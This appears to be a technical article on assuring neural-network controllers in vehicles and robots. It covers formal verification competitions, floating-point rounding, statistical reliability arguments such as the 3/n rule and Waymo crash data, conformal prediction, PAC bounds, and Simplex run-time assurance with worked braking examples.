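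Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they contain operations that straight lines approximate badly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the benchmark's designers limited their transformers to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation to make verification feasible. The designers also removed the problems that a basic method could solve, so 61.5% is a score on hard cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. That result needs independent confirmation, because the designers had also removed cases with easily found counterexamples and warned that the remaining ones might not expose an unsound tool. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

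A solve rate does not measure safety, because it counts counterexamples as well as proofs. In the traffic-sign row, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, so the winner's 80% came entirely from finding ways to make a sign reader change its answer.

Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. For one network that classifies small photographs, verifiers could guarantee correct answers on 66% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, they could guarantee only 35%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 57%, compared with 84% for the first version.

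Verifiers can themselves be faulty. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate checker could examine them, much as the core of a proof assistant does. This would also help people trust AI-written tools. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems and had no incorrect results.

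### From one command to a whole journey

To prove that a vehicle stays safe, engineers must analyse the closed loop, in which the network's command moves the vehicle, the movement changes the sensor readings, and the network uses those readings to produce the next command. The usual method, reachability analysis, begins with a set of possible starting states. A tool bounds the commands the network could give from that set, then bounds where those commands could take the vehicle before the next decision. The resulting set of states becomes the starting set for the next step.

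Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because each one is used to compute the next. Suppose the cart is x metres from the line it should follow. The network commands a correction u = −x, and the cart completes half of it in each period, so x becomes x + u/2, which is half its previous value. But a tool that stores x and u as separate intervals, each from −1 to 1, calculates only that the new x is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten periods the cart is within a millimetre of the line, while the tool's bound has grown to 58 metres. Practical tools avoid this by storing formulas that keep u linked to x, and by dividing the starting set into pieces.

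Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for verifying closed-loop systems. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, all with controllers of no more than a thousand neurons. In one benchmark, a car follows another at about 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly slows. All four tools proved in less than four seconds each that the network keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

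A small drone with 12 state variables was harder to verify. The tool CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone's network brings it to the right height and keeps it there. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. A third tool, JuliaReach, failed unless the drone started within a much smaller region.

No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Its network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and simulations suggest that it obeys the limit. Jain and colleagues certified a controller for a similar task, but it had eight parameters and was found by a search that selected for provability. Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network that steers a robot around an obstacle, but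 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

Safety can also depend on what happens outside the network. In a benchmark based on ACAS X, an aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below. A set of small networks gives the pilot an instruction every second. Three tools proved that the aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart vertically over the next ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. The same networks fail to maintain that separation if the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

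A proof also holds only for the update timing it assumes. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, models the network as updating continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption.

Closed-loop verification has advanced more slowly than verification of networks on their own. JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks, but Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged from 2025.

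Engineers can sometimes find a function that shrinks at every step, like the one in the docking certificate, and prove that it does so throughout a region, which spares them from following the loop step by step. Learned barrier functions, which mark out a safe set, rely on similar proofs. VNN-COMP includes 80 problems that involve proving that a function shrinks in this way for a simplified drone, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. But the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a second network, so the proofs apply to that approximation, and someone still has to establish how closely it matches a real drone.

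### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers model a neural network as computing with exact real numbers, but the computer in a vehicle rounds. A common format, 32-bit floating point, keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose a neuron takes a braking request x between 1 and 2, adds 100,000,000, and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the output is x, so one can prove that it is always at least 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x to 100,000,000 changes nothing. The subtraction then gives 0, and the vehicle doesn't brake.

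The answer is correct if the software adds the two large numbers first, but in practice graphics processors and optimising software often change the order of additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore argues that verifiers, which bound the ideal network, should bound the deployed one instead. Trained networks rarely contain numbers this extreme, but they do add up thousands of terms, each with a small error.

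The same problem arose in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample on fixed reference software. If it violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, they neither penalised the tool that found it nor counted it against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so borderline verdicts still depend on the implementation.

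An applicant could prove a stronger property than necessary, such as that braking is always at least 1.1, and show separately that rounding never reduces braking by more than 0.1. The second step is the difficult one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that ruling out a cascade of small errors requires reasoning about the code of the whole network, and that tools that do this scale poorly to large networks. VeriPhy could account for all its rounding because its braking rule was short.

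### All the images of a runway

ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical meanings, so an engineer can define a region such as "an intruder within a given distance, approaching from the left". A camera supplies thousands of pixel values, and no formula separates the images that show a runway from those that don't. It is easy to define the set of images whose pixel values are all close to those of one photograph, but that set contains mostly copies of the photograph with noise added, and it leaves out a photograph of the same runway taken an hour later, when the shadows have moved.

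One solution is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its designers attached an image generator, a second network that draws the view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so its input region is easy to write down. Each problem is to determine whether the steering command stays close to a simpler formula that engineers can analyse further. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 problems, and the property held in 59 of them.

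These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce, but two numbers cannot represent snow, glare, fresh paint and a parked fuel truck. The engineer has substituted the generator's defined set of images for the undefined set that a real camera could produce. No theorem connects the two sets, so only experiments can show how well they match.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, avoids the learned generator by using a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate what a camera would see. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. But each problem covers only a tiny camera movement, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, so verifying a robot's whole path across the room would take an enormous number of proofs.

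### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and outputs the movements of a robot. These models are built from transformers and often have billions of parameters. In 2026, the verifier α,β-CROWN had trouble verifying even transformer image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Specifying what to prove is a greater obstacle than the size of the network. An engineer would have to define a region of instructions as well as a region of images. A small language benchmark in VNN-COMP illustrates the difficulty. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated rewordings of each. A language model turned these into lists of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing the results. The tools then checked whether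 a small network classified every point in the box correctly. The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662 of them. However, a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks, and vision-language-action models are one kind. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, judge that applying formal verification directly to them meets severe problems of scale and specification. They write that the goal should "not be to prove the foundation model correct in the abstract". They would have the model produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties, and focus proof on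 the rules that use it. They would also put a monitor and a verified backup controller around this system, an arrangement called Simplex. They don't rule out verifying foundation models, and they accept that smaller networks for control and perception are realistic targets.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes work on extending verification to language models as "well under way", and the developers of NeuralSAT have published a method aimed at large GPT models. In a January 2026 tutorial, the organisers of VNN-COMP named vision-language-action models as a reason for verification. Taylor Johnson, one of the tutorial's two speakers, also co-wrote Zheng and colleagues' paper, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

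Faster tools could make some direct proofs worthwhile, such as a proof that slight camera noise cannot turn a robot's "lower the cup" into "drop the cup". But faster tools would not define every kitchen or every way of asking for a cup, so Zheng and colleagues have the stronger case on the main point. Some properties, such as a limit on the speed of the robot's arm, are simple enough to state for all inputs. However, an engineer can usually enforce such a limit with a few lines of ordinary code that run after the model, and those lines are much easier to prove correct than the model.

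## Guarantees drawn from testing and statistics

Counting failures in tests can support some claims that can't be formally proved. An engineer who can't define every possible image of a warehouse aisle can still send an autonomous cart down real aisles and record how often it hits something. The result is a probabilistic bounded guarantee, which usually contains two probabilities.

The claim "with 95% confidence, the cart touches the crate in at most one approach in a thousand" contains two numbers. One in a thousand is a limit on the probability of failure on demand, which here is the fraction of approaches in normal work in which the cart touches the crate. The 95% describes the test method. If many engineers tested carts this way, at least 95% of them would calculate an upper limit above their cart's true failure rate. Neither number is the chance that this particular cart is safe. To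 calculate that, an assessor must use Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with an estimate, made before the tests, of how likely the cart is to be safe.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and failures in different hours are independent. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ is high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean test would be a surprise, so the engineer rules that value out. The highest value that survives satisfies

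e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the 95% upper limit is therefore about three failures per thousand hours. Showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours. The rule also applies to separate trials, so the claim about the cart needs about 3,000 approaches without a touch.

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Strictly, an engineer who retrains the cart's network has to start counting again.

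### Miles of driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

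Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If they really caused 20% fewer deaths, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence would need about 11 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

The software researcher Derek Jones (2025) objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND's hypothetical fleet was too small. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, against 400 years for the RAND fleet. A larger fleet does shorten the wait, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is a deployment, so the public would take the risk before the evidence was available.

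Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million three months earlier. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
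| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few events, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. So for serious injuries, the fleet has produced the kind of evidence that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical to gather before release. It hasn't done so for deaths alone, which would require 275 million miles without a death. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference.

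Independent researchers found a smaller but large advantage in older data on a broader class of crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

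Waymo's record has several limits as evidence. It pools many software releases, so no single version has driven all those miles. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles are driven without a passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that its airbags fire whether or not the car is empty, and airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

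Even this fleet has driven far too little to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. With no failures, that would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

### The arguments of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 examined possible ways around this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

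Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years.

Running tests faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs rarely, and a flight controller handles ten or more per second. Testers must also determine whether each answer is right. Engineers cannot simply combine several separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure rates, either. Multiplying assumes that the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment can confirm at such low rates.

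Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in the million-hour figure before testing began.

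They then asked where such a strong belief could come from. One possible source is a good development method. If the method has produced n successful systems and no failures, and the observer again began with no opinion, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Proof is another possible source, but in 1993 they knew of no application for which it gave practically complete assurance. The proof of seL4 has weakened that judgement for small conventional programs, but not for learned controllers.

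Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. They reject the reading of the 1993 work, sometimes cited by engineers, that sets a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheap computing, for example, has made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

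### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers know something about a car before they put it on the road, so an assessor may reasonably begin with some confidence in it. But a Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can defend.

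Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate per mile is no higher than an engineering target ε, and the lowest rate that current vehicle technology could achieve. Support for θ might come from verified safety subsystems, simulation and the record of similar products. The method then uses whichever prior distribution fits these statements and gives the least favourable result.

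Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the fatality rate is at most p, and the car has driven n miles without a death. The least favourable prior makes a good car only just good enough and a bad car only just too bad, because a clean record distinguishes those two cars least. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

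The death rate for human drivers, p, is 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target rate, ε, is a hundred times lower. The table shows how far the car must drive without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident in the claim.

| Prior confidence θ that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

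An assessor who can justify 90% needs only a quarter of the RAND mileage. The bottom row shows how much this saving depends on the prior belief. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini conceded that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The method also doesn't make aviation's target practical to demonstrate by testing. With θ at 90% and a target a hundred times better than one failure in a billion hours, 95% confidence still requires about 750 million failure-free hours.

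A single death changes the calculation drastically. Under the least favourable prior, a good car is now one that almost never kills anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car isn't good. If the lowest achievable death rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, an assessor who began 90% confident that the car was good would need about 1.6 billion miles with no further deaths.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors who try to use incomplete operational data conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They consider a monitor in a car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If its log records four errors in 50,000 decisions but not their type, the errors could be needless interventions or missed dangers.

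### Safety margins around pedestrians

The methods so far evaluate a whole system by its failures. Conformal prediction instead measures how wrong a predictor tends to be, so that a robot can allow for the error. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can verify.

Suppose the cart has a network that predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next three seconds. The engineer proceeds as follows.

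1. Record n encounters that played no part in training the network. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each encounter a score, here the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment in the three seconds.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the quantile q.
4. Have the planner treat every point within q of a predicted position as occupied, after allowing for the width of the cart and the person.

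With nine encounters, the scores in metres might be 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 1.20. For a miss rate of 20%, the margin is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70 metres. In a new encounter, the pedestrian has at least an 80% probability of staying within that margin.

If the new encounter and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the eighth recorded score only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 20%. The argument needs no assumption about how people walk or how good the network is, although a bad network produces a wide margin.

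This 80% is an average over possible calibration sets and new encounters, so the margin from any one set may cover less than 80% of future encounters. With nine calibration encounters, about 7% of sets produce a margin that covers fewer than 60% of future encounters. A larger set reduces this risk.

Very low miss rates again need a lot of data. With nine encounters and a miss rate of 5%, the required position is the tenth, which doesn't exist, so the margin is infinite. A miss rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 encounters, and one in a billion needs about a billion. A miss doesn't always mean a collision, since the pedestrian may stray away from the cart, but the guarantee doesn't specify how often that happens.

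### When new encounters differ from the recorded ones

Suppose the engineer calibrates the cart on warehouse staff and the company then holds a family open day. Children change direction more suddenly, so the scores rise and the 80% guarantee no longer holds. Coverage falls by at most five points if no event's probability has changed by more than five percentage points, but someone has to justify that limit before the open day.

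Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the margin after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès showed in 2021 that this keeps the long-run share of misses near the chosen rate even when the surroundings change. But a long-run average gives little assurance that a robot is safe, because the misses could all come in the first minutes of an open day.

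The cart's own behaviour can also break the condition. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lars Lindemann and colleagues built conformal margins into a motion planner, assuming that the robot's actions do not change how pedestrians move. Real pedestrians do react, and if a wider margin makes the cart stop earlier, they may learn to step in front of it. If the engineer then recalibrates on new encounters, the cart's behaviour changes again, and theirs may too.

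*Perceive With Confidence* (Anushri Dixit and colleagues, 2024) presents a neater solution for static obstacles, tested on a four-legged robot. A robot's route determines what its camera sees, so images from one route don't represent another. The method therefore calibrates on whole environments instead of single images. Its score measures how much the detected outlines of obstacles must grow to contain the real obstacles from all the viewpoints considered, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which route the planner picks. In hardware trials in unfamiliar indoor spaces, the method reduced missed obstacles by 93.3% and improved safety by 40% relative to the comparison methods. The safety improvement rose to 46.7% when the robot moved faster. Such trials are useful for comparing methods but can't confirm a low failure rate, since even 30 runs without a failure only support an upper limit of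 10% on that rate.

High average coverage can also hide dangerously low coverage for a subgroup. Suppose 95% of the people the cart meets are adults on foot, and the margin covers 99% of those encounters. The other 5% use wheelchairs, and the margin covers only 20% of encounters with them. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95%, so the cart meets a 95% guarantee while mispredicting four out of five encounters with wheelchair users.

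The engineer can calibrate each group separately if there are enough recordings of each and the cart can identify which group applies. But without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual situation, because most exact situations never appear in the calibration set.

Fleet statistics average over different situations in the same way. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark for collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer for rear-end collisions.

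### Bounds for learned policies

Conformal prediction and the 3/n rule both need data that was not used in training. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound can be calculated from the same data that the engineer used to select a policy, or rule for choosing actions. "Approximately correct" means that the policy fails in at most a fraction ε of new environments. "Probably" means that this holds with confidence 1 − δ over the random choice of training environments.

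The bound has to allow for the selection. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 candidate policies in the same n environments and keeps one that never fails. A policy with a failure rate above ε passes all n with a probability of at most e^(−εn), but there are 1,000 chances for a bad one to get lucky. To keep the total chance below δ, the engineer needs

n ≥ (ln 1,000 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, that is about 990 environments, compared with 300 for a policy fixed in advance.

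A network with a million 32-bit weights has so many possible settings that the same formula would require over two billion environments. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting the settings. The engineer specifies a probability distribution over policies before training, and the bound loosens as training moves further from that distribution. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues applied this idea to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021). All the data can still be used for training, which matters when each environment takes a lot of work to build. Otherwise, it is simpler to keep 300 environments out of training and apply the 3/n rule.

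## Switching to a verified backup controller

An engineer who cannot prove a network correct or test it for a billion hours can still limit the harm from its mistakes. The Simplex architecture, the oldest form of run-time assurance, lets the main controller operate only while a verified backup controller could still return the system to safety, so its guarantee does not depend on how often the main controller is wrong.

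### From factory upgrades to aircraft

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a promising change to a plant's process because the last attempt to alter the control code had shut the process down. Ordinary redundancy doesn't solve this problem. If three computers vote and only one has the new software, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, but if two have the new software and it contains a bug, their faulty output overrides the correct one.

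Sha and colleagues instead let the new software run as long as the plant stayed within set limits, with a trusted controller ready to take over. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless its base keeps moving. Audience members could rewrite the control software and insert any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a machine that deposits thin films during semiconductor manufacturing.

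Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gave the principle its name. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. A verified checker confirms in one pass that the result is in order, and also stops the fast program from adding, deleting or altering items. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct regardless of who wrote the fast program.

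Nobody can check a steering command in this way, because there may be no agreed correct command to compare it with, but a monitor can check the command's effect. Sha's rule is to carry out a command if the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards, and to reject it otherwise. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

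The name "run-time assurance" came later. Nagarajan and colleagues trace its use for this kind of system to a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

### The safety theorem

A state in which no accident is happening can still be unsafe, because an accident may already be unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour.

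For a given recovery controller, let S be a set of harmless states such that if the controller takes over anywhere in S, every state during the next decision period is harmless and the period ends in S. A different recovery controller may have a larger or smaller S.

At each decision, the monitor works out every state that the main controller could bring about before the next one. It leaves the main controller in command only if both of these conditions hold:

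- every state during the period is harmless;
- the period ends in S.

Otherwise, the recovery controller acts for that period. The theorem is that a system that starts in S never reaches a harmful state.

The proof is by induction on the number of periods. The first period starts in S. Now suppose that a given period starts in S. If the main controller acts, the monitor has already verified that the whole period is harmless and ends in S. If the recovery controller acts, the same follows from the definition of S. In either case the next period starts in S, so every period is harmless.

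The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace or retrain that controller without redoing the proof. But they do have to trust the monitor's predictions. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that a physical failure can change how the system responds to commands, so the original design no longer works. Sha adds that faults in the main controller must not be able to corrupt or delay the recovery controller. For example, if the main controller and the monitor share a processor, the main controller must not be able to use up all the computing time.

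### The cart's braking rule

Suppose the warehouse cart is travelling towards the crate at v = 10 metres per second. It can brake at b = 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to A = 2. The monitor decides every T = 0.1 seconds. The recovery controller brakes fully until the cart stops.

Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/(2b), or 10 metres. S therefore contains every state in which the distance d is at least v²/(2b).

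Switching at 10 metres would be too late, because the network's last command may have been to accelerate. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the network could give in the next period:

- The cart covers vT + ½AT² = 1.01 metres before the next decision.
- Its speed rises to v + AT = 10.2 metres per second.
- From that speed it needs (v + AT)²/(2b) = 10.404 metres to stop.

The network may therefore keep control only if

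d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b),

which is about 11.41 metres. This one inequality covers both of the monitor's conditions. Because the cart only moves forwards, d shrinks throughout the period, so if there is enough room at the end there was enough room all along.

If the crate is 11.42 metres away, the network keeps control and may accelerate. If it does, a tenth of a second later the crate is 10.41 metres away and the cart is moving at 10.2 metres per second. At that speed the rule requires 11.85 metres, so the recovery controller brakes, and the cart stops 6 millimetres from the crate. If the monitor had left the network in control for another period at 11.40 metres, the cart would have needed 14 millimetres more to stop and would have hit the crate at about 0.4 metres per second.

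The monitor can wait longer if it uses the network's proposed command instead of assuming the worst one. Replacing A in the rule with the proposed acceleration gives 11 metres if the command is to hold speed, and exactly 10 metres if it is to brake fully. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses this type of check for a simulated rover. The rover's monitor simulates one time step with the proposed command and checks whether the rover could still stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle.

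### A standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns the Simplex idea into a general architecture. ASTM, a technical standards organisation, developed the standard with unmanned aircraft in mind. The table lists the architecture's parts, with the cart as an example.

| Part | Job | On the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work, without having to meet the usual assurance requirements | The network |
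| Input manager | Checks data from untrusted sources before the trusted parts use it | Compares the camera's distance with a second sensor's |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a recovery | Applies the braking rule |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source | Connects the network or the brake controller to the motors |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Brakes fully |

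Every part except the complex function needs assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues, who described a draft of the standard, say these parts need the same level of assurance as the complex function. The scope of the published standard is less specific and requires the level determined by a safety assessment. That level will often be the same, because if the monitor fails while the network is behaving unsafely, nothing is left to prevent an accident.

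Designers must also show that every operating point has a suitable monitor and recovery function, which the standard calls coverage. They choose the dimensions that describe an operating point, such as speed or sensor range. If the cart's sensors can detect a crate only within 8 metres, the braking rule holds at that distance only up to about 8.2 metres per second. Above that speed, the cart may detect the crate too late to stop. Designers can fit better sensors or brakes, or forbid higher speeds.

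A monitor can watch only what the aircraft does, without examining the complex function's commands, as in ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones. If the drone crosses a set boundary, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. A person can also fill one of the roles in the table. In an example with a learning autopilot, the automatic recovery function acts first, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot if the recovery function fails.

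ASTM expects the architecture to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, though regulators may not agree in a given case. Simplex was originally meant to allow such upgrades in factories.

### Several monitors at once

Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, which has a separate monitor for each hazard: hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft, leaving permitted airspace and losing the engine. The architecture grew out of Auto GCAS, a system that automatically pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, and prompted the first edition of the ASTM standard in 2017.

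When a monitor detects danger, it requests a manoeuvre and reports how serious the consequences would be. A selector that the engineers call the "moral compass" chooses the request that addresses the most serious hazard. It follows preset rules about when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Another component translates the request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot. If checks find that part of the system is not working properly, a second switch lets the safety monitors keep working in an emergency mode.

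Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one "mother of all" monitor because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. But the safety theorem doesn't automatically extend to the combination, because each monitor's safe set assumes the aircraft will perform that monitor's recovery. Suppose a drone is flying towards a ridge with an airspace boundary just beyond it. A climb would clear the ridge but cross the boundary, and a turn would avoid the boundary but hit the ridge. The drone can be in both safe sets even though no available manoeuvre avoids both hazards.

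The moral compass would sensibly select the climb, but the drone would still break the airspace rule. To guarantee both properties, designers would need one safe set that covers the hazards together. Finding that set requires analysing the hazards jointly, and separate monitors were meant to avoid that complexity. Nagarajan and colleagues list the choice between competing monitors and recovery functions as a problem for further research.

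NASA has flight-tested a simpler ranking of backup responses on small drones. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues monitored an ordinary commercial autopilot on an eight-rotor drone. The drone was to land immediately if it lost satellite navigation or had less than 200 seconds of battery life left. It was to fly to an assigned landing place if it lost the pilot's radio link, and hover if an obstacle was within 50 feet. If several hazards occurred together, immediate landing took priority, followed by the assigned landing and then the hover.

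A formally developed checker also made sure the ranked response was possible. It allowed a hover only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation and velocity, since a drone can't hold its position without a reliable estimate of where it is. It always allowed an immediate landing.

In the first 61 flights, the system only recorded what it would have done. In another 54, it sent its commands to the autopilot. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and after each response the pilot flew the drone past the hazard before restarting the automatic flight. The tests are therefore evidence that the system can detect hazards and choose between responses, but they provide much less evidence that a drone could complete a whole recovery by itself in a real city.

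### Checking the backup's plan during operation

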